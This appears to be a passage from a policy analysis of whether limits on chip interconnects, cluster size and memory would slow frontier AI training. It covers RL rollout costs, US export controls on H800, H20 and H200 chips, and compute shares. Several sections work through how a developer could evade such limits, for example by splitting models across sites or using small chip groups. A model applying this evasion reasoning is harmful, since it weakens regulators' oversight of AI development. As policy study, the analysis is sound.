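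In Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72 racks, each chip can send and receive 900 GB/s, while InfiniBand typically provides 50–100 GB/s. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 could generate each text at up to 67 tokens per second over 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s) InfiniBand and about 1,200 on an NVL72. Both figures are theoretical ceilings on the speed of a single text, which matters more to a customer waiting for a reply than to a developer running thousands of rollouts at once. At the lower ceiling, a 50,000-token rollout would take 12 minutes, which is short enough for the training runs described earlier.

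SemiAnalysis, a research firm, runs InferenceX, the most extensive set of independent tests. Nvidia and AMD provide hardware and help to tune it, but the code is public. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that when running DeepSeek-R1 at 60 tokens per second per text, each chip in a GB200 NVL72 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200, the equivalent chip in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage, because chips can generate text that fast only by working on a few texts at once, and a job that small fits in one server.

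The table shows later results for larger models. Each figure is the cost per token on an eight-chip server divided by the cost on a 72-chip rack of the same chip generation. The number in brackets is the speed at which each text is generated, in tokens per second. The table draws on SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* and *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, and on its comparison of chips on coding-agent sessions.

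| Model | Workload | Lower speed | Middle speed | Higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 2.2 (76) | 3.3 (120) | 1.0 (164) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 3.8 (71) | 2.8 (129) | 0.9 (187) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | Coding-agent sessions | 4.0 (90) | 2.9 (155) | 1.5 (220) |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | Coding-agent sessions | 3.9 (76) | 3.3 (119) | 4.6 (161) |

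The R1 test used 8-bit weights and the others used 4-bit weights. An hour on a rack's chip costs only 2–8% more, so the ratios almost entirely reflect differences in output per chip.

Rollouts can run at lower speeds than any of these, where the cost gap sometimes disappears. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* gives the same cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro on both systems at 50 tokens per second, $0.011 per million tokens. Patel and colleagues found that at 35 tokens per second, eight-chip B200 systems could be the cheapest way to run R1. But Kimi K3 still cost 2.7 times as much on the server at 50 tokens per second, probably because it needs more memory. At four bits per weight, it takes up about 1,400 of the server's 2,304 GB, while V4 Pro takes up about 800 GB.

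All these ratios are unstable. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kimi K3 cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much to run on the server as on the rack. By November the factor was 3.3 to 4.6. The server's costs had hardly changed, so better software for the rack probably explains the increase. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement within 26 days of that model's release. SemiAnalysis also warns that some of its DeepSeek results count only the chips that generate text, or only those that process prompts, so comparisons between systems are uneven. Some results for eight-chip servers come from several servers joined by InfiniBand, so eight isolated chips could do worse.

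### What a limit would add to the cost of rollouts

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that a model can run on roughly as many chips as it takes to hold it in memory, which was about ten for some of the best models at the time. They thought larger pods, of "perhaps around 128 chips", were significantly more efficient, but they had no measurements of inference at that size and noted that there was little public data on large inference clusters.

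The later tests support the judgement that larger groups help, but most of the gain seems to come before groups reach 128 chips. In a second LMSYS test, which simulated a technique for generating several tokens at once, 72 chips came within 6.6% of the output per server that DeepSeek had recorded with groups twice as large. Large groups also lose time because some experts are used more than others, so the chips holding them take longer and the rest sit idle. LMSYS found in simulations that this waste grows with the number of servers, though keeping extra copies of heavily used experts reduces it.

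The following estimates are for large mixture-of-experts models on recent chips, compared with a developer who faces no limit.

| Most chips allowed on fast links | Cost of rollouts at about 50 tokens per second | At about 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1–3 times | 2–4 times |
| 16 | 1–2.5 times | 1.5–3.5 times |
| 72 | 1–1.1 times | 1–1.1 times |
| 128 | About the same | About the same |

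The figures for eight chips come fairly directly from the SemiAnalysis results. Those for 16 are interpolated, because none of the recent tests covers that size, and on 80 GB chips the factor could be as high as five. The tested workloads also differ from those in RL. The fixed tests have eight times as much input as output, whereas a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens in answer to a short question. Generating output gains more from large groups of chips than processing input does, so the penalty for such rollouts could be at the upper end of the range.

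The cost of the whole RL run rises slightly less, because the trainer's costs stay the same. INTELLECT-2's workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as its trainer, so tripling the cost of rollouts would have made the run about 2.6 times as expensive. That would put a company at a serious disadvantage to its competitors, but it is far less than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted from their limits on pre-training.

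The total cost can also be small. LMSYS estimated that its 72-chip system generated tokens for $0.20 per million. INTELLECT-2's trainer used at most about 37 billion tokens of rollouts. Generating that many with DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $7,400 at LMSYS's price and less than $40,000 at 5.2 times that price.

### Cheaper ways to run rollouts in small groups

A smaller model avoids most of the penalty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, cost $0.004 per million tokens on an eight-chip B300 server and $0.006 on a rack, both at 50 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* later gave $0.001 for both. Kimi K3 cost about 26 times as much as V4.1 Flash on the server at 50 tokens per second, so the choice of model affects cost far more than domain size does. Developers can also distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate its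 output, then continue RL on the smaller model, though it may not become as capable.

Compressing the weights lets a model fit on fewer chips without reducing its number of parameters. A trillion parameters take 500 GB at four bits each, which fits on seven H100s with 60 GB to spare, or on two B300s. Compression can slightly reduce answer quality. Patel and colleagues found that R1 scored very slightly lower on simple math problems at four bits than at eight.

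Another method lets a model propose several tokens ahead and check them all in one pass, so it reads its weights less often. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, this cut the cost of running R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a factor of 4.4, which is larger than all but one of the ratios in the table of servers and racks. The method saves less when the chips are working on large batches. Both small and large groups of chips can use it, so it reduces the cost of evasion more than it reduces the relative penalty for using small groups.

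Fast text generation matters less in agent tasks because the model also spends time waiting. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, note that the simulated computers and websites for these tasks mostly run on ordinary processors, and that the model has to wait when a simulation responds slowly. Tasks that involve operating a computer often last several hours. Suppose a rollout needs ten minutes of writing and 30 minutes of waiting. If a small worker writes at a third of the speed, the rollout takes 60 minutes instead of 40, or 1.5 times as long. It is unclear how much time frontier developers' agents spend waiting.

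While a rollout is paused, a worker can switch to others, but it has to keep the paused rollout's cache, move it to slower memory or recompute it later. With many long sessions open at once, memory may become a tighter constraint than link speed.

### Which limits reach a rollout worker

Limits on links between groups hardly affect rollouts. The 72 H100s in the LMSYS test generated about 200,000 tokens per second in total, which is 3.2 Mb/s at two bytes per token. A 25 Gb/s link could carry nearly 8,000 times as much. The rollout traffic is about three times the 1 Mb/s cap between pods, but Scher and Thiergart think text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would bring it well under the cap. Weight broadcasts are the larger problem for an evader under such a cap.

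Prime Intellect's *Scaling*, a guide to the company's training software, also describes separate servers as the standard setup for inference, as in INTELLECT-3. With this setup, each copy of the model has to fit within one server, normally on eight chips. The software can also join servers for very large models.

Limiting how many chips can share fast links raises the cost of rollouts, but counting chips becomes less effective as each chip gains memory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could show it wasn't running large models by having pods of only four chips. At one byte per parameter, four H100s, with 320 GB of memory, can't hold DeepSeek-V3, but four B300s, with 1,152 GB, can hold a model with a trillion parameters. A small group of better chips can even be cheaper to use than a larger group of older ones. SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3, running at 103 tokens per second,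 cost $0.16 per million tokens on an eight-chip B300 server and $0.24 on a 72-chip rack of the older GB200.

A limit on total memory is harder to get around. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 GB, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB before the worker stores any cache. Running such a model on unsuitable hardware is also expensive. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives a cost of $4.85 per million tokens on H200s, about 90 times the $0.054 on a GB300 rack. This is partly because a server with eight H200s has only 1,128 GB, so the model has to span two servers, and partly because the H200 is an older and slower chip.

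An evader could still split the model by layers across sites, as SYNTHETIC-2's contributors did, or keep most of the weights in ordinary memory, which the draft treaty doesn't count. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs DeepSeek-V3 on a $10,000 server with a consumer graphics card at nearly 20 tokens per second. An eight-chip H100 server costs roughly $250,000, but when it runs as part of a large group, it can produce about 1,000 times as much output. The same output therefore costs about 45 times as much on the $10,000 server.

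The treaty's memory limit therefore makes rollouts expensive only for the very largest models. To keep a 4-bit trillion-parameter model out of unregistered groups of chips, regulators would have to lower the limit below 500 GB, which is less than the 640 GB in a single standard server with eight H100s.

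## What happened when the United States capped chip-to-chip links

From October 2022 until late 2023, American export rules kept the most powerful AI chips out of China unless their chip-to-chip links were slower than a set speed. The rules were meant to hold back China's military use of AI, not to make computing power easier to inspect, but they are the closest thing to a real-world test of an interconnect limit. Chinese developers trained strong models on the chips with slower links, and the US government soon stopped using link speed as a criterion.

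### A threshold with two conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export certain chips to China, and exporters could expect a refusal in most cases. The rule covered only chips that met two conditions.

One condition was a score of at least 4,800 for computing power. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and the H100 about 15,800. The other condition was a total link speed of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory.

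A manufacturer could therefore escape the rule by reducing either number. Nvidia kept the computing power the same and slowed the links. The A800 was an A100 with 400 GB/s links instead of 600, and the H800 was an H100 with 400 GB/s instead of 900.

This limit was very mild compared with those proposed for AI treaties. The H800's 400 GB/s is 3,200 Gbit/s, or 128 times the speed at which machines start to count as one cluster under MIRI's draft treaty. It is more than three million times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart would allow between pods. The rule also did not slow the network between servers. DeepSeek made up for some of the lost speed by giving each eight-chip server eight 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand cards, according to Zhao and colleagues.

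### DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a single cluster of 2,048 H800s. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip worked throughout. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, failed runs or salaries.

The slower links mattered most for tensor parallelism, which exchanges data between chips at every layer, so DeepSeek avoided it during training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company instead divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages and spread the experts in each stage over 64 chips in eight servers. One complete set of experts occupied 1,024 chips, half the cluster.

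This layout sends a lot of data between servers, so DeepSeek wrote its own communication software. DeepSeek paired the forward calculation for one piece of a batch with the backward calculation for another, so the chips could compute on one piece while the data for the other was travelling. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. With this setup, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip had to handle communication instead of training.

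The final figures show little sign of a large slowdown. V3's training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each H800 averaged about 330 trillion operations per second. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with full-speed links, and its figures work out to about 340 trillion per chip. In a similar check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to predict that V3 would take 2.5 million chip-hours, only about a tenth below the real number.

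Neither comparison isolates the effect of the links. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used to train Llama. But a mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently than a model like Llama. DeepSeek might have finished noticeably sooner with H100s, but nobody has published that experiment.

### The reinforcement learning behind R1

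DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying RL to the V3 base model, and published the details in *Nature* in September 2025. It first trained R1-Zero with RL alone, then used what it learned to produce worked examples and train R1. All costs below assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Work | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, all training | 2,048 H800s | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million |
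| R1-Zero | 512 H800s | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Worked examples for R1 | Not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. The export rule therefore mostly tested pre-training, which DeepSeek managed despite the slower links. RL was too small a part of the work for those links to matter much.

The R1-Zero run is more useful as a guide to what RL needs. The model, which has 671 billion parameters, generated 8,192 rollouts at a time. DeepSeek split these into 16 batches and updated the weights after each, so the last batch in each round came from weights 15 updates old. That is about the most delay the smaller models in the controlled experiments could tolerate, and R1-Zero kept improving for 10,400 updates.

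Those updates amount to 650 rounds in 198 hours, or one new round of rollouts about every 18 minutes. At one byte per weight, a 25 Gbit/s link could send the full model to a separate rollout worker in under four minutes. At INTELLECT-2's 590 Mb/s, the same transfer would take two and a half hours, unless the developer sent only the changed weights.

DeepSeek ran R1's rollouts and updates in one cluster, so R1 is not an example of RL on loosely connected chips. A developer confined to groups of 16 chips could have matched DeepSeek's 512 chips with 32 groups, each with enough memory to run the model. But the trainer would not have fitted in any of the groups, because at the usual 16 bytes per parameter it needs more than 10,000 GB, over eight times the draft treaty's memory limit.

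### Why the government dropped link speed

The A800 and H800 were legal to sell to China for about a year. In October 2023, before DeepSeek had trained V3, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old threshold. The bureau had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its press release also cited public comments and recent technological developments, and stated plainly that the Bureau of Industry and Security was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. (In one reply to a public comment, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the parameter, but the thresholds it adopted do not include it.)

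The new rule controlled any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, however slow its links. This included both the A800 and the H800.

The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence even if its score was as low as 1,600. For example, a 400-square-millimetre chip with a score of 4,000 would have a density of 10 and need a licence. A separate tier with lower density thresholds required exporters to notify the government in advance.

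The density test addressed the same weakness that worries the designers of cluster-size limits. Without it, the bureau explained, a buyer could combine many smaller chips to match the power of the restricted ones. Export Compliance Daily quotes an official describing the target as "chiplet workarounds", in which a company strings small chips together. The bureau restricted the small chips as well, rather than the links that would join them. A government can do this through export controls, but not if it wants to regulate chips already in use.

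### The H20 and the work it suited

Nvidia responded with the H20, which cut computing power and restored the links.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

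The H20's score is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9. The lower tier of the 2023 rule began at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips scoring at least 1,600, so the H20 fell just below both thresholds.

The H20 was a poor chip for pre-training, with 15% of the H100's computing power. But generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has about a fifth more than the H100. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2023 that the H20 would generate text more than 20% faster than the H100. A server with eight H20s also has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per weight, while eight H100s have 640 GB, which is too little.

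The same qualities make the H20 useful for rollouts, though less so when a worker processes very large batches. A chip performs two operations per weight for each text in the batch. With 8-bit weights, the H20 can process about 37 texts in the time it takes to read the weights, and the H100 about 295. The H100 becomes faster than the H20 at around 44 texts. In a mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V3, each expert processes only a thirty-second of the texts, so the H100 becomes faster only at about 1,400. Long rollouts also favour the H20, because the speed of reading their key-value caches depends on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it.

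A developer could therefore use H20s to generate rollouts and keep faster chips for the trainer. The rule was meant to limit training, but it still allowed the sale of a chip suited to generating rollouts, which is the largest part of an RL run.

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025. According to an Nvidia securities filing, the new licence requirement applied to the H20 and to any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, so link speed was briefly a criterion again. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

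### Performance, memory bandwidth and quantity

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China if the American government received 25% of the revenue, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Chips that the bureau would previously have expected to refuse now get a case-by-case review if they meet these conditions:

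- a computing score below 21,000;
- memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s;
- total exports of the product to China, measured in computing power, of no more than half of what American customers have received.

The H200 scores about 15,800 and reads memory at 4,800 GB/s, so it qualifies, as do weaker chips such as the H20. Exporters must declare the link speed and have an independent American laboratory confirm it, but the rule sets no maximum speed. The H200's links run at 900 GB/s, which would have counted against it in 2022. Memory bandwidth, which the 2022 rule explicitly left out of its calculation, is now one of the main limits.

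The rule also covers remote use. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter has to list any intended users from China and several other countries. The buyer and its customers need the bureau's agreement to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence. This condition would be hard to apply to a chip that only generates rollouts, because it does not train any weights, but the list of users would still show who was renting it.

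Few H200s had reached China by July 2026, when Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A lack of American effort was apparently not the reason, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

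China also restricts chip imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. A company whose chips are split between countries would have a practical reason to try RL with distant rollout workers.

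### A weak test of clusters

The H800 episode is good evidence that a moderate cap on each chip's links does not stop a capable developer from pre-training a strong model. DeepSeek's engineers were unusually skilled, but other developers also trained models on H800s. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used them to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, and MiniMax used 512 of them for three weeks of RL. DeepSeek has also released much of its communication software, so later developers need less skill to train on chips with capped links.

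The episode is much weaker evidence about strict limits. DeepSeek adapted to links running at 44% of their normal speed inside each server and to an ordinary fast network outside it. Its method needed that network and would have been unworkable at 1 Mb/s or even at 25 Gbit/s per server. The export rule's failure therefore does not mean that pods would fail too. But it suggests that regulators should expect developers to redesign their software around whatever link a rule slows, and that a limit with only a small margin will not last.

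Limits on cluster size were almost untested, although the 2022 rule did require a licence for exports to any Chinese "supercomputer". It defined this as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a large hall with about 600 square metres of floor.

Those number formats matter in scientific computing, but AI training mostly uses shorter ones. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. Nvidia had cut the H800's 64-bit performance so far that only the 32-bit threshold mattered. Reaching it would take about 3,000 H800s. DeepSeek's 2,048 provide roughly 137 petaflops at 32 bits, so even this cluster was probably too small to count.

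Enforcement depended on what exporters knew about their customers, not on inspections. One commenter warned the government that a Chinese owner could quietly enlarge a computer after the sale. The bureau replied that it would keep adding known supercomputer operators to its list of restricted buyers. It did not expect exporters to obtain statements from every computer user in China. It had predicted that the provisions on supercomputers and chip factories would bring five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the controls on chips.

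Another commenter asked whether the type of connection mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it meant thousands of processors in one location joined by a high-speed network, not computers "connected together through the internet over long distances". A developer who kept a trainer and its rollout workers at separate sites, each below 200 petaflops, would have fallen outside the definition.

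## How much frontier compute is loosely coupled, and how much a limit still reaches

When DeepSeek turned its V3 model into R1, the RL took only about 5% as much chip time as V3's training, so a limit that obstructed pre-training would have obstructed nearly all of the computation. Developers have since increased RL much faster than pre-training, and they also use a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. They rarely publish the proportions, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates.

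### Reinforcement learning grows from 1% to half

Until about September 2024, most language models took roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New techniques for training reasoning models then made RL a much more effective use of compute. Epoch AI estimates that they allowed a developer to cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

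In June 2025, Patel and AJ described spending on RL as generally small compared with pre-training. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that, according to xAI, this was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total and cost $490 million, based on what was known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. An equal split would mean about 123 million H100-hours of RL.

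Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, so equal chip time does not mean equal computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training uses 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed and RL 5–20%, though an appendix gives 1–10% for RL. At 5–20%, Grok 4's RL would have used 2–9 × 10^25 FLOP. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts it slightly higher, at about 10^26. An inspector enforcing a FLOP ceiling needs these numbers, but chip time better measures how much a cluster-size limit would delay a project.

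Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for RL as for pre-training, but were probably close. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a more specialised developer, used more compute on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. Digital Applied is a marketing firm, so this is weaker evidence than a technical report. Cursor kept the same base model and scaled up the RL twentyfold, which is much the same strategy that a developer evading a cluster-size limit would follow.

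RL compute cannot keep growing this fast. When RL is 1% of a run's total compute, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold makes the total 5.5 times as large, from two units to eleven. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the rapid growth could not last much more than a year, and that developers would then return to increasing total training compute.

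### Experiments, synthetic data and customers

A company's final training runs are a small part of its computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference. The totals come from press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion as that year's share of research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the costs were spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.

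OpenAI spent only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The largest item was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Together, the low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that RL took 1–30% as much compute as the base model, so the estimate is not independent evidence about RL's share of compute.

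Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run by dividing its FLOP by the speed a chip achieves in practice and multiplying by the chip's hourly price.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
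|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model and falls to about 12% without it.

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Small experiments can run at separate sites because they do not depend on one another, but testing a pre-training method at large scale requires a large cluster. The estimates do not show how much went to each kind of experiment, but they suggest that a cluster-size limit would leave much of a company's research intact, including the search for better algorithms.

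Denain and Wu point out that someone who copies published methods can skip many of the experiments. Final runs would then make up more of the work, so a limit might delay an imitator's project more than one would expect from a typical company's budget.

These figures may already be out of date. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but gives no breakdown by type of work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company would come to use 20% of its compute for synthetic data, 35% for experiments and 5–10% for running its own AI researchers. If that happened, most of the company's computing would not be part of any training run.

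### How much more reinforcement learning buys

The share of compute that goes to RL matters less if extra RL adds little capability. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that it adds much less than extra inference does. The evidence comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One chart shows scores on a math competition, AIME, rising with RL compute, and the other shows them rising with the compute used per answer. Both cover a hundredfold increase, and in both the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

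score = *a* + *b* × log10(compute)

Here *a* is a constant, and *b* is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, so *b* is about 30. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so *b* is about 16. RL therefore needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, and going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

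A later OpenAI chart supports this estimate. It shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL increased 10,000-fold, from early in o1's training to the end of training for its successor, o3. Ord also compared the finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, so a tenfold increase in RL was worth about as much as a threefold increase in inference.

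The comparison with pre-training is more speculative. Two earlier studies estimated that it takes about 1,000 times more inference to match a hundredfold increase in training. Ord combines this estimate with the o1 and o3 results and calculates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from a hundredfold increase in pre-training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

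Ord wrote his analysis partly to answer two critics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued that RL makes models much better even when they use the same number of tokens. Josh You of Epoch AI had argued that the jump in tokens per answer would happen only once, and that further gains would come from more RL. In reply, Ord compared two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from 3.6. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

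Other critics object that inference alone cannot replace RL. Extra tokens eventually stop helping a weak model, and RL raises the point at which they do. A model from before the reasoning era would not match o3 by writing 100 times as much. Ord accepts that RL makes longer reasoning useful. The remaining dispute is mostly about who pays for it and when, since RL is a one-time expense but longer answers cost more every time someone uses the model.

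The slope is also disputed. Rollouts get longer as a model learns to reason, and R1-Zero's grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much compute is enough for only ten times as many steps. Developers could limit the length, or write more training tasks instead of reusing the old ones. One critic guesses that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, far less than Ord's estimate of a million times. Ord's data also come mostly from one company and a few benchmarks. The finding that RL has strongly diminishing returns seems sound, but exactly how much RL is needed to match a given increase in pre-training is much less certain.

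Diminishing returns to RL make a cluster-size limit more effective at the frontier, where developers have already done a lot of RL. They help much less when an evader starts with a base model that has had almost no RL, because the first few tenfold increases take little compute.

### Better answers without further training

Inference-time scaling raises capability after training has ended, so a limit on training cannot prevent it. A developer barred from training a larger model can let an existing one reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and choose the best. Separate sites can work on different attempts and exchange only the question and the answers. A single long chain of reasoning is harder to split across sites, but it needs only one group of chips large enough to hold the model.

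In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. The gains from inference often level off after a few tenfold increases. They are greatest for tasks that people solve through long, methodical work and tasks whose answers a program can check, such as some kinds of math and programming.

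The main constraint is the number of chips. If every answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This would be a serious problem for a company with millions of customers, but less of one for a group that wanted a few very good answers, for example about how to make a weapon.

Developers can also use inference to improve a later model's weights. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. With this method, a model uses a lot of compute on each problem, and its successor learns to produce similar answers with less. Data generation is loosely coupled work, so a cluster-size limit would delay only the training that follows.

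### Pre-training speeds up again

Claims that compute is moving away from pre-training became less convincing in November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They give each model's log-perplexity, or pre-training loss, on text that it had not seen in training:

log-perplexity = − average of ln(*p*)

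Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct next token, and lower scores mean better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A score of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

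*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The large improvement in pre-training came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

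The steep part of the graph has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied all its accumulated research at once. If so, the steep rise partly reflects catching up and may not continue. Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

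The graph does not show how much compute OpenAI used, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP. The graph is strong evidence that pre-training still matters to OpenAI's progress. But a lower loss can come from better algorithms or data as well as more compute, so the graph is weak evidence about pre-training's share of the compute budget.

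Pre-training loss also doesn't measure the capability that RL adds, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan argued in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Better pre-training thus added 10 points to GPT-4o's score, while RL and the longer reasoning it makes possible added 22.

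Pre-training and RL therefore both remain important. Pachocki regards most other methods as ways to harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. Even if that is right, a developer can apply those methods to a base model long after someone else has trained it.

### The tightly coupled part sets the pace

Suppose a share *t* of a project's chip time is tightly coupled and a limit makes that part take *s* times as long. If the rest continues at full speed, the project as a whole takes

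*t* × *s* + (1 − *t*)

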